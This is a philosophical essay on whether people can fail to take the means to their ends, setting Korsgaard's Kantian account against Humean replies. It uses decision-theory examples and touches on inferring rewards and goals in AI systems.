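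Now suppose Amelia has learned to control her tongue and is pursuing harmony. She hopes that her mother will gradually become less overbearing and that they will end up with a healthy relationship, which is what she wants most. But harmony will never bring this about, because her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her. A Humean can criticize what Amelia is trying to do, and not only what she does, because pursuing harmony does not serve her end.

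Korsgaard could fairly reply that this is just a false belief. Hubin agrees that Amelia need not be irrational. He says only that, given what she values, standing up to her mother is advisable, and that people who ask for advice want to know what will work, not what they could reasonably believe will work. That is real criticism, but it does not show anyone breaking a principle about the means people *believe* necessary. To show that, suppose a friend convinces Amelia that only a confrontation will help. She still intends to repair the relationship, but she goes on placating her mother because confrontations frighten her. She now knows that what she is doing conflicts with her end.

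In the last version, a healthy relationship would take so much of Amelia's time and attention that she could achieve nothing else she cares about. This is no objection to the end itself. But as long as she values it for its own sake, she keeps working at it, even though she knows it is hopeless. She would better achieve her other ends if she stopped caring about this one, so a Humean can advise her to get rid of it, provided that the burden of doing so would not be too great.

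So even a Humean can tell someone to give up an ultimate end, but only for reasons that come from that person's other ends. A Humean cannot say that the end is irrational in itself. Hubin thinks, rightly, that demanding more would beg the question against Humeans. Korsgaard's complaint was that a Humean could never find anyone at fault, and a Humean can answer that complaint without ranking people's ultimate ends.

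### What there is to a desire besides acting on it

All three versions assume that we can know what Amelia values from more than just what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives an example of what other evidence there can be. If Nora wants tea, she will typically make some. She will also find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, she will keep thinking about it, and having some will seem like a good idea. Philosophers have based a theory of desire on each of these effects.

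The most widely held theory of desire says that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Even on this theory, a person can want something without acting to get it. Janet craves a mango but has none at home and can't be bothered to go to the shop. She is disposed to get one, and would if it were more convenient. But this doesn't help much with Howard and his injections, because if the strength of a desire is just the strength of a disposition to act, it is natural to say that Janet wants to stay at home more than she wants a mango, and that Howard wants to avoid the needle more than he wants to live.

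Other theories tie desire less closely to action. On a pleasure-based theory, wanting something to be the case consists in being disposed to be pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it does not. Galen Strawson defends a theory of this kind and imagines creatures he calls Weather Watchers, who have thoughts, feelings and desires but no disposition to do anything. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that consists in having one's attention drawn insistently to considerations in favour of something. Hubin prefers to speak of what a person intrinsically values, and mentions that a Humean might include regret at missed opportunities in this attitude.

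With these theories, a Humean can argue that Howard may still want to live when he refuses the injections. Suppose that as he puts on his coat to leave the clinic, he is miserable about the years he is throwing away and cannot stop thinking about his daughter. He has these feelings as he refuses, so we need not explain them as a later change of mind. They are evidence that he still wants to live, even though he walks out.

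### How people fail to do what they want

Such evidence does not yet explain why Howard leaves. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu (2011) offers an explanation in reply to Korsgaard. He considers a Humean who believes that people always do what they expect will best satisfy their desires, and that doing this is what makes an action rational. "Best" means that how far each possible outcome would satisfy their desires is weighted by how likely they think it is. If both claims measure desires in the same way, nobody can act irrationally, so Sinhababu measures them differently. What a person does depends on the force her desires exert when she decides, while what it is rational for her to do depends on their standing strength, which they have even when she is not thinking about them. For example, Aisling, a shopkeeper, may want Ireland to be free more than she wants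 any amount of money, even while she is in a dreamless sleep.

The two measures can diverge because seeing or imagining something vividly makes us want it more urgently, an idea that Sinhababu takes from Hume. Suppose Howard's standing desire to live past fifty has a strength of 10, his standing aversion to needles has a strength of 4, and he is certain what each choice will bring. In the clinic, the sight of the needle triples the force of his aversion to 12. Being sixty is too remote to picture clearly, so the force of his desire to live stays at 10, and he leaves. Given his standing desires, he should stay, and he has no false belief about the injections. If the sight only doubled his aversion, to 8, he would stay despite his fear. Knowing this, he could look away from the needle or try to picture himself at sixty. So the principle that he ought to take the means to living can help him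 decide what to do in the waiting room.

Sinhababu points out that we need standing desires to explain ordinary behaviour, so he has not made one up just to convict Howard of something. A man who is trying to quit smoking avoids smoky places because he knows he will give in if he smells smoke. A stronger standing desire to quit, together with the effect of the smell, explains both why he would smoke in a smoky room and why he avoids going into one. We learn about this desire partly from what he does, but contrary to the doctrine of revealed preference, conduct can be evidence of a person's ends without settling what they are.

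Rage fits the same pattern. An angry man has the insult vividly in mind and may break a window even though he knows he will have to pay for it. Depression is harder to fit because it seems to weaken the pull of nearly everything rather than inflame one desire. A depressed man may care about keeping his job, know that he must get up now to keep it, and stay in bed. Distraction differs from both. The woman who intends to shop for groceries may be so absorbed in a novel that she doesn't stir, although she would say at once, if asked, that she still means to go and has to leave now. Sinhababu's account of vividness does not cover all of these cases, but his distinction does, because in each case a desire keeps its standing strength but fails to move the person, who believes nothing false.

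Korsgaard recognizes failures of this kind herself. Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* explains that she had earlier used the term "true irrationality" for cases in which someone does not choose an obvious and available means to her end, and had argued that Hume overlooked them. Korsgaard's *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) describes an addict who takes heroin and tells himself that just this once it will do no harm. She thinks the craving overcomes his will, and he makes up the excuse to hide his loss of control from himself. She rejects the alternative explanation that the craving first clouds his judgment and he then acts sensibly on a false belief. Her account seems true to life, and a Humean who distinguishes standing desires from momentary forces can accept all of it.

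### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that he does this intentionally, not by reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them with explosives. Quinn could not see how this state gave the man "even a prima facie reason to turn on radios", meaning a reason that other reasons might outweigh. If Humeans think reasons come from states that dispose us to act, it is unclear why any other such state should provide one.

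Hubin replies that being disposed to do something is not enough to count as valuing it. Someone may be disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, or to become tongue-tied when talking to a celebrity, without valuing either. He adds that he knows of no Humean who has claimed otherwise.

These examples are too easy, because nobody falls asleep in a meeting by working out how to do it. The radio man, however, looks for radios and chooses effective ways of turning them on. The action-based theory of desire therefore implies that he wants the radios on, and a Humean who accepts that theory has to answer Quinn. Michael Smith answers that the man would not *like* the world to be the way he is disposed to make it. Smithies and Weiss say instead that he is not disposed to feel attracted to the prospect of turning on radios. They prefer attraction to enjoyment because the two can differ, as when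 someone looks forward to a retirement that will bore him.

Either answer makes Quinn's example useful to the Humean in one respect. An observer who knew all the radio man's beliefs and watched him hurry from room to room would naturally conclude that turning on radios was one of his ends. If turning them on is not one of his ends, because he doesn't care whether they are on, then a person's conduct and beliefs together do not determine that person's ends, contrary to Korsgaard's third premise.

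But Hubin suspects that Quinn had a deeper worry, which no richer account of desire would remove. Suppose the man feels satisfaction whenever a radio comes on and regret whenever he has to pass one by. We can still wonder whether he has any reason to turn them on. Quinn thought the man would need to believe that doing so led to something good.

Smithies and Weiss disagree, though they do not hold that all reasons come from desires. They say a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it cannot form beliefs about what is good. In their view, people have a reason to do something only if they could rationally conclude, by reflection alone, that they have one. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing in favour of turning on radios. If he felt attracted to it, he would find a feeling that presented it in a favourable light. Smithies and Weiss accept that, by the same reasoning,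 someone with a yen to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, although the reasons against are usually much stronger.

Attraction makes it easier to understand why someone would turn on radios, but it is less clear that the attraction gives him a reason to do so. The argument assumes that anyone who reflects on a feeling of attraction can see that it gives them a reason. Quinn would deny this, and people who think there is no reason at all to drink the paint will probably agree with him.

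### Whether "really wanting" smuggles in a norm

Korsgaard objected that the psychological way of separating ends from conduct adds a requirement to pursue what one "really wants". Her lecture on egoism argues further for this. If someone is about to drink white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, we can truthfully say that she does not really want to drink it. We cannot say that a heroin addict does not really want heroin in this sense, because he knows what it is and, in an ordinary sense, obviously wants it. Korsgaard concludes that the word "really" must conceal "a substantive view about what it is rational to want".

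She is arguing there against the view that everyone really wants only what fits with his own greatest overall satisfaction, which she finds "not only false but hilarious" as a description of human beings. But Hubin and Sinhababu do not need to hold this view. If an addict's standing desire for heroin outweighs his desires for everything he will lose by taking it, Sinhababu's theory implies that taking it is rational. This may be unwelcome, but it shows that he has not tacitly assumed a preference for respectable ends.

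Sinhababu does, however, give standing desires priority over momentary ones, and this isn't always attractive. For example, a miser who has long cared more about money than about strangers might come across an injured cyclist, be moved by the sight, and pay for a taxi to the hospital. On Sinhababu's theory, the vividness of the scene has made him act irrationally. Many people would say that it made him notice something he usually ignores. More detail about the miser's psychology would not settle who is right, so Korsgaard has good grounds for calling the priority of standing desires a normative claim.

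Hubin can accept this, since he denies only that Humeans *add* a norm when they distinguish ends from conduct. He also points out that a Humean who drew no such distinction would face the same demand. Even if Howard's ends were whatever his conduct revealed, someone could ask why those ends give him any reason to act. So trying to make the instrumental principle possible to violate does not create the need for a norm about ends.

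That seems correct, so Korsgaard's charge that nobody could break the principle fails against Humeans like Hubin and Sinhababu. On their accounts, Howard can intend to go on living, know that he needs the injections, and still refuse them. It is a separate question why valuing a long life, or having wanted one steadily for years, should count in favour of having the injections.

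## Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Korsgaard's charge that a Humean agent could never fail to take the means to its ends resembles a result in the mathematics of choice. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that we can describe an agent as choosing the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, some utility function fits anything an agent might do, even behaviour that looks self-defeating.

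### Defining preference by choice

The economists' doctrine of revealed preference, on which choices determine preferences, comes close to implying this result. If a diner's preferences stay constant, an economist who observes enough of the diner's choices between dishes, and between gambles over dishes, can assign each dish a numerical utility. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

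Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that defining utility from choices makes it far too easy to count as rational. If someone chooses x over y, the economist declares that the person prefers x and assigns x a higher utility. On these definitions, Sen wrote, "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency".

Sen also complained that economists expected a single ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarize his idea of what should be done, and describe what he chooses. But a woman who spends her holiday nursing a neighbour may be doing what she thinks she should, while knowing that a week by the sea would be better for her. One ordering cannot record both facts. Sen concluded that anyone with no use for such distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

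Hubin thinks Sen conceded too much by making an exception for inconsistency. If choices alone determine preferences, he argues, nobody can be inconsistent either.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual example of inconsistency is a trader who owns A and pays a dollar each time to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A. She seems to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, which violates transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. Decision theorists call her a money pump, because she ends up with A again but has lost three dollars, and anyone could repeat the trades with her.

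Suppose that her utilities attach to the item she holds, and that we measure them in dollars. Her three trades then imply:

- u(B) − 1 > u(A)
- u(C) − 1 > u(B)
- u(A) − 1 > u(C)

Adding these inequalities shows that the sum of the three utilities, minus 3, would have to exceed the sum itself. This is impossible, so no utility function of this kind fits her.

We had to assume that she would rather keep a dollar than lose it. If we assign utilities to combinations of an item and a sum of money, and assume nothing about whether more money is better, the trades imply only that she prefers owning A with three dollars less to owning A with all her money. That preference would be strange but not contradictory.

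Utilities can instead attach to histories, meaning complete records of what happened and what she did. She receives three offers and can pay or refuse each time, so there are eight possible histories. We assign a utility of 1 to the history in which she pays every time and 0 to the other seven. Paying three dollars to get A back is then the best thing she could have done.

The same trick works for any agent. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible course of events. For a given policy, let a whole history have utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent who follows the policy produces only histories with utility 1, whatever else happens. Her expected utility is therefore 1, and since no history has a higher utility, no other policy can do better.

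Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses a slightly different version, which gives the agent one point for each step at which she follows the policy. This works as long as every history has the same length or goes on forever. But it fails for a machine whose policy is to switch itself off at noon. By staying on, the machine would lose one point at noon but might gain many more in the afternoon, so switching off would not maximize the total. Scoring the history as a whole avoids this problem.

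The construction cannot help anyone predict behaviour. If we have watched the trader pay twice, a function that assigns 1 to paying three times fits what we have seen, and so does a function that assigns 1 to paying twice and then refusing. The construction also cannot help her decide whether to pay a third time, just as an end fixed by his own conduct could not help Howard in the waiting room.

Hubin's example of an all-you-can-enjoy spa shows that the problem extends beyond artificial utilities. Arnold pays a dollar to sit in the Jacuzzi after a hard day's work. He pays another to move to the sauna, another to swim, and a fourth to get back into the Jacuzzi. Like the trader, he has paid three dollars to end up where he started, but nobody thinks him a fool. We can easily see why he would want to sit in warm water again after a tiring swim. If the trader likewise wanted to own each item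 for a short time, her trades would be just as sensible. Their conduct is the same, so if we judge them differently, it must be because of what we believe they want.

### Limits on telling outcomes apart

Some fine-grained outcomes are plainly legitimate, so we can't rule them out altogether. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example of Sen's about a polite guest whose host will eat whichever fruit the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and the small apple over the big one. His choices form a cycle unless we distinguish taking the big apple over a small one, which would be rude, from taking it over an orange, which would not.

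John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. We can make his preferences transitive by splitting "home" into two outcomes. He then ranks staying at home after turning down Rome first, followed by visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

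Broome noticed that the same move would make anyone's preferences transitive. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates this with Herb, an investor whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has peculiar feelings about which shares are offered together. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as separate outcomes, his preferences are transitive too. Without some limit on splitting outcomes, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

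Broome proposes that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really would be cowardly, that is such a difference. This limit is not purely formal, because applying it requires deciding which preferences are rational. Broome uses it against the moderate Humean, who holds that preferences must be consistent but that no preference is irrational by itself. He argues, in a passage Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean allows any pattern of preferences.

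This is much closer to Korsgaard's conclusion than the mathematics alone. If Broome is right, a requirement of consistency has no force unless there are also rational requirements on what people prefer.

James Dreier suggested that Humeans could escape the problem by asking Maurice what he cares about. Nobody could offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down Rome, since turning down Rome is not part of that choice, but he can still have a preference between the two. If he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome, the distinction matters to him, and his cycle of preferences makes sense. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and did not care about the difference, he is irrational by his own standards.

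Mamou objects that this test can reject reasonable preferences. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but hers arises because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may have no unusual attitude to staying at home, so she would fail the test that Maurice passes, though her preferences are just as reasonable. Mamou concludes that a good description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent, and that decision theory presupposes such a description rather than supplying it.

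Broome's limit on splitting outcomes also has problems. Filipović imagines that Maurice, if he refused the mountains, would spend the day watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. We can't easily tell whether feeling silly justifies splitting the outcome unless we already know whether Maurice may rationally treat the outcomes as different. And if it does justify splitting, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings should not. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

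Dreier's idea seems broadly sound to me, though his test needs repair. If Herb wants only a higher return, which share he turned down makes no difference to that, so a Humean can tell him that his choices do not serve what he wants. If he instead cares about the pairings themselves and would give up money to avoid the ones he hates, a Humean has to accept his preferences, which Broome would find too permissive. But the Humean theory is not empty, because it can still criticize Herb in the first case. Broome is right that the limits on splitting outcomes cannot be purely formal, but they can be psychological.

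### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to infer goals from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to recover a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, from behaviour that they assumed to be optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell looked for one under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

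Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the behaviour is optimal, since people are irrational in systematic ways. They represented a person as a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the person if the planner turns that reward function into the policy the person follows. They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

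Three of these pairs are especially simple. The first combines a zero reward with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. The second combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for all others. The third combines a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with the negative of the second pair's reward function.

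Several pairs fit Howard's refusal of the injections. He may be perfectly rational and prefer avoiding the needle to staying alive. He may be perfectly anti-rational, so that he most wants the injection and always does the opposite of what he wants. Or he may want nothing and walk out anyway. A fourth pair is the description most of us would give, that he wants to live but panics. His conduct does not favour this pair over the others.

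Scientists usually choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this does not help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given pair. A program for a degenerate pair needs little more than a description of the policy itself, whereas a program for a realistic pair must also separate a person's wants from all of his biases. If a realistic pair fits, reversing both its planner and its reward gives another pair that fits, with almost nothing added to the program. Someone trying to help Howard, knowing only his conduct, could therefore not tell whether to promote what he wants or its opposite.

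Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about the reward or the planner that we cannot establish by observation alone, such as an assumption that people in a panic tend to act against their own wants. They differ from Korsgaard's norms, because we can use the assumption about panic to interpret Howard without believing that he ought to want to live.

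### What gives talk of goals some content

Shah applied the point to a common argument about advanced AI. Coherence arguments, such as the money pump, are meant to show that an agent who does not maximize expected utility will sometimes do worse than it could have done for certain. Some people inferred that any sufficiently intelligent system would pursue goals in the world. But a robot that only twitches also maximizes some utility function, one that ranks histories of twitching highest. So maximizing a utility function does not imply that a system is directed at a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, goes further and argues that coherence pushes agents towards pursuing goals.

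A claim about an agent's goals can start to rule out behaviour once we restrict what its utilities can attach to. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) assigns value only to the state of the world at some final time. Suppose an agent in this setting has one move left, and it swaps A for B if it holds A, and B for A if it holds B. The first swap requires B to be worth at least as much as A, and the second requires A to be worth at least as much as B, so the agent cannot strictly prefer either. We could still fit this behaviour by making A and B worth the same, which is equivalent to Ng and Russell's zero reward. The restriction therefore rules out behaviour only if we also require that the agent is not indifferent.

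Work on the preferences of language models relies on a similar restriction. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, each described in a short text, and fitted utilities to the answers. They found that larger models made more coherent choices. This was a discovery because a model could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles would have been impossible if the researchers had counted "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as separate outcomes.

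We can also make assumptions about how an agent gets from its goals to its actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents who receive a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random, and who therefore take better actions more often but not always. We can infer from these frequencies how strongly the agent favours one action over another. In a single environment, many rewards still fit, because an immediate payoff and the prospect of a later one can lead to the same choices. But if we observe the agent with two different rates of discounting the future, or in sufficiently different environments, we can recover its reward up to a constant. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because they assume nothing about the planner. Without such an assumption, we may be unable to identify the reward however many environments we observe the agent in.

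Simplicity is useful once we have made such an assumption. If we assume that a chess program is competent, "it is trying to win" is a short description that predicts its moves in games we have not seen, whereas the history-based function has to list the moves one by one. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg asked whether a system's behaviour is better explained by a goal or by a mechanical rule linking inputs to outputs. The mechanical rule would explain the twitching robot's behaviour much better.

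MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), measured how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. The history-based function would give every fully predictable system a perfect score, so the measure is informative only if the investigator limits which goals to consider.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model a goal, so there is no need to infer one, and measures how far the model uses its abilities to reach it. The researchers tested models on the parts of a task separately, worked out how well each should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with how well it did. Most of the models fell short. If a model can do every part of a task but does not put the parts together, a lack of ability does not explain its failure. This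 is somewhat like Amelia's failure when she can keep quiet about the curtains but does not.

### How far the parallel with Korsgaard goes

Korsgaard's opponent fits a person's ends to his conduct and beliefs, and the history-based construction fits an agent's utilities to its policy. Either method lets us describe anything the agent does as success, so the description cannot guide the agent or help anyone predict what it will do. The mathematics therefore supports the first half of her argument, against Humeans who define ends by conduct.

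It does not support the second half, where she argues that means can be required only if there are norms for ends. To restore predictive content, we assumed that the trader values items and money, or that only the final state matters, or that an agent takes better actions more often. None of these assumptions implies that anyone *ought* to want anything. A biologist can predict where a spider will build its web by assuming that its goal is to catch flies, without thinking that the spider has any reason to catch them.

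If the spider builds its web somewhere hopeless, the biologist may have been wrong about its goal. A description does not become a norm just because conduct could conflict with it. To say that the trader has made a mistake, we need reason to think that she really wants the items and the money, which psychology may provide. We also have to assume that she ought to act coherently on what she wants, and no restriction on her utility function explains why she ought to.

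## Korsgaard's own account of why we must take the means

On Korsgaard's view, people ought to take the means to their ends because of what it is to will an end. *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard 2024) gives the example of a woman who *wills* to be healthy, and does not merely want to be. She has set herself to cause her own health. Means are just the causes available to her, so she has set herself to use them. As long as she wills to be healthy, she must therefore exercise if her health requires it. Her reason to exercise doesn't come from her desire for health, though that desire may have given her the idea. She would have the same reason if she cared little about her health and looked after it only because she thought it her duty.

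In her lecture on egoism, Korsgaard treats this as part of a general view of reason, on which rational principles describe what a mind does, not what happens in it. Suppose a man believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off. These beliefs might cause him to believe that the match is off without his seeing how they are connected. He would not then have inferred it, just as someone who is made to fall off a cliff has not jumped. To infer it, he must put the two beliefs together himself, as logic directs. According to Korsgaard, willing is active in the same way. The woman who intends to shop for groceries has to determine herself to get on her bike, and it is not enough for a want and a belief to cause her to do so.

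Korsgaard calls this giving oneself a law. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, takes the law to be a general principle about what counts as a reason. Someone who goes to an action film because he is in the mood for one accepts that, other things being equal, such a mood is a reason to see one on other evenings too. Korsgaard thinks that without such a principle we could not tell a person's choices apart from the psychological forces acting on him.

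Her critics complain that this makes desires irrelevant. Korsgaard pictures a person "backing up" from her desires to consider whether to act on them, and if desires lie outside reason, it is hard to see why they should count for anything in that decision. Pendlebury replies in *The Kantian's Desire* that desires can originate outside reason and still matter in deliberation, because reason gives them their importance there.

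### Commitment and compliance

Kant said that whoever wills the end also wills the necessary means within his power. He called this proposition analytic, meaning true by virtue of the concepts in it. If it held without qualification, and willing the end of shopping included willing to get on the bike, a woman who did not will to get on the bike would not be willing that end. Nobody could will an end and refuse the necessary means, so the principle could not work as a command. Korsgaard would then face the problem she raised for Humeans, that nobody can break the instrumental principle.

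Kant qualified the proposition by saying that it holds "insofar as reason has decisive influence on" a person's actions. That allows for people who will an end and fail to will the means, but it doesn't explain why they ought to do what a fully rational person would do.

Korsgaard's solution is that willing an end commits a person to taking the means but does not guarantee that they will take them. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, quotes her description of willing as an inward act of "prescribing the end along with the means it requires to yourself". When Howard resolves to live, he prescribes the injections to himself. If he then runs out of the clinic, he disobeys his own instruction, which he could not do if he had never given it.

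This works well for Howard, but the guest on the windowsill is a harder case. He doesn't even intend to go through the window, so it is unclear in what sense he has prescribed going through it to himself. In another passage that Kong quotes, Korsgaard writes that if you do not follow the instrumental principle, "you are not willing the end at all". If so, the guest no longer wills to live and has broken no principle.

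A footnote in *How We Can Be Free* suggests a better formulation. Korsgaard writes there that particular hypothetical imperatives are not analytic, since that would suggest that we could not fail to conform to them. Instead, the instrumental principle is a standard that belongs to the nature of willing, and attempts at willing can fall short of it. She compares this to grammar. Speaking English means being guided by its rules, but a tourist who says "he don't know" is still speaking English, only badly. Likewise, the guest can will to live, but will it badly.

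This raises the question of how badly someone can will an end and still count as willing it. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard addresses the same problem about bad actions by proposing that the principles people act on can unify them as agents to different degrees. *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, a critical notice of the book, objects that she never explains this unity well enough for the answer to work. The objection is fair, but it may not matter much in the guest's case. We can recognize mistakes in English even though there is no sharp line between bad English and no English, and the same may be true of mistakes in willing an end.

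### From willing to ends with authority

So far nothing in the account requires people to think well of their ends. Korsgaard arrives at that requirement by asking how someone can stick to an end when she is tempted to drop it. In a sentence Wallace quotes, she says that to stay committed I need something to tell myself, "something better, moreover, than the fact that this is what I wanted yesterday".

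1. The instrumental principle applies to the ends a person wills, not to everything she wants.
2. To will an end is to be committed to it, even when other desires pull her away.
3. She can stay committed against those desires only if she takes the end to be more than something she happens to want.
4. To take an end to be more than that is to think that there is a reason to pursue it.
5. So the instrumental principle applies to a person only if she thinks that there are reasons to pursue some ends.

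Suppose that by three o'clock the woman on the sofa would much rather rest than shop. If her only reason to shop was that at breakfast she wanted to, she now has no reason to resist her wish to rest. She does have one if she thinks her children need a proper dinner.

Korsgaard considers a "heroic existentialist", who does without such an answer. He pursues an end simply because he has chosen it, without supposing that it was already good. An example would be a man who decides to walk from Vienna to Trieste and admits that nothing favours Trieste over anywhere else. Korsgaard seems unsure whether such a person is possible. If he is, she thinks he must at least treat his own decision as a reason. Kong quotes her as saying that "your willing the end in a sense makes it good".

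If the existentialist is possible, Korsgaard's conclusion is much weaker than it appears. The only norm for ends he accepts is to pursue what he has willed. Pursuing Trieste largely means taking the means to get there, so this norm adds little to the instrumental principle except that he should not drop the end merely because he feels like it. It doesn't tell him what to will, and it may not even hold him to his decision. If only his decision binds him, he can reverse it at the first steep hill, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with that.

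The argument also concerns only what people must *think* about their ends. Kant's poisoner may be convinced that his victim's death is worth bringing about, but his conviction doesn't make it so. An instrumentalist could therefore accept all five steps and say that everyone who wills an end wrongly thinks it worth bringing about. On this view, people would still have to take the means to their ends, but no end would have rational authority.

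To rule this out, Korsgaard needs the bolder claim that rational choice really confers value on what we choose. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* attributes to her the view that our rationality gives value to the projects we take up. On its own, this view would make the poisoner's project valuable too. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard avoids that result by adding that willing an end gives a person reason to take the means only if both are morally permissible. This condition denies the poisoner a reason to take the means, but it relies on a moral norm about ends that the five steps did not supply.

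### Willing an end one sees nothing good in

Wallace rejects the third step. He imagines that, in a spiteful mood, he resolves to burn all his roommate's books and then does it, without believing that it is good or justified in any way. If asked what he can say to himself that is better than "this is what I wanted yesterday", he can answer that he has resolved to do it. He won't regard that as a justification, unless he is a heroic existentialist. But Wallace sees no reason why people can't carry out an intention that they cannot justify to themselves.

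The burning is a case of akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment about what is best. Akrasia often takes persistence and skill. Someone may decide at midnight to buy a bottle of rum, though he thinks he shouldn't, find the first shop closed and the second out of stock, and drive on to a third. Wallace calls this effectiveness in pursuing ends one does not endorse "cleverness". The instrumental principle applies to the rum buyer, as it did to the smoker who had to ask a stranger for a light, although neither man thinks he has good reason to pursue his end.

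Korsgaard might answer that the book-burner must see *something* good in what he is doing, or he would not be tempted. Wallace agrees that anger can make burning the books seem attractive, but he thinks people can have such thoughts without believing them. Stephen Darwall suggested to Wallace that the principle might apply to the burner on the hypothesis that his end is valuable. Wallace replies that this would not explain why the principle applies, because the burner rejects that hypothesis.

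He also thinks Korsgaard is wrong to model choice on belief. It is paradoxical to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", because to believe something is to be committed to its truth. It isn't paradoxical to say "I really ought to stay in, but I'm going out", because people can decide what would be best without deciding what they will do.

Wallace concedes to Korsgaard that if he believed he ought to spend next Saturday reading admissions files, it would be peculiar for him to intend to watch the game instead. He would hope not to act on his intention, so he could hardly plan around it. Commitment without endorsement is also fragile in the short term. Someone burning books without endorsing it would almost certainly stop if he became interested in a football game on television.

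Korsgaard's third step is therefore plausible for long projects, but the instrumental principle applies to short ones too. Wallace seems right that commitment makes the principle apply, with or without endorsement.

He still has to explain why commitment has this effect. Broome had proposed that to intend something is to be set to make a proposition true, so by ordinary logic a person also intends whatever must be true if that proposition is. Wallace objects that this wrongly counts side effects as intended. To drive to his class in autumn, he must crush the acorns on the street, but he need not intend to crush them, just as a dentist need not intend her patient's pain. Broome answers that a person need intend only the necessary means, and is merely set to make the side effects true. Wallace thinks Broome must then explain what intending something involves beyond being set to make it true.

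Wallace's own explanation relies on the idea that nobody can intend what he thinks impossible. The man who intends to buy rum therefore believes that he can get it. Suppose he also believes that he can get it only if he intends to drive to the third shop, and he is aware that he doesn't intend to. These three beliefs conflict. He can make them consistent by forming the intention to drive or by giving up on the rum.

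The instrumental principle, in its restricted form, applies only when he believes that he must intend the means *now*. This answers the objection that his beliefs don't conflict if he can still decide to drive before the shop closes. Another objection is that he could remove the conflict just by coming to believe, falsely, that he intends to drive. Wallace replies that this belief would be irrational too, because people can normally tell what they intend.

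This is an alternative to Korsgaard's theory, since it explains the requirement without any norm for ends. But it implies that the guest on the windowsill goes wrong by having incoherent beliefs about whether he can survive, and most people would say his mistake is something else.

### What a single lapse costs

Korsgaard also considers a person who never holds to an end. If any passing desire could divert him, nothing he did would be his own choice, and he would be only a place where desires competed. On this view, people must follow the instrumental principle to be agents at all.

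Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver object that a single lapse does not destroy anyone's agency. If the woman stays on the sofa this afternoon, she will still be an agent this evening and can shop tomorrow. Even if she has every reason to remain an agent, that gives her a reason not to lapse too often, which she can satisfy while staying on the sofa today. Similarly, people who want to keep their teeth have a reason to brush regularly, but they won't lose a tooth by skipping one night.

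Korsgaard could reply that she is not recommending the principle as a way to preserve agency. The tourist's "he don't know" is a mistake even though he will go on speaking English, because the rules of English apply to each of his sentences. If the instrumental principle is a standard for willing, it also applies each time the woman wills something, however good her record is.

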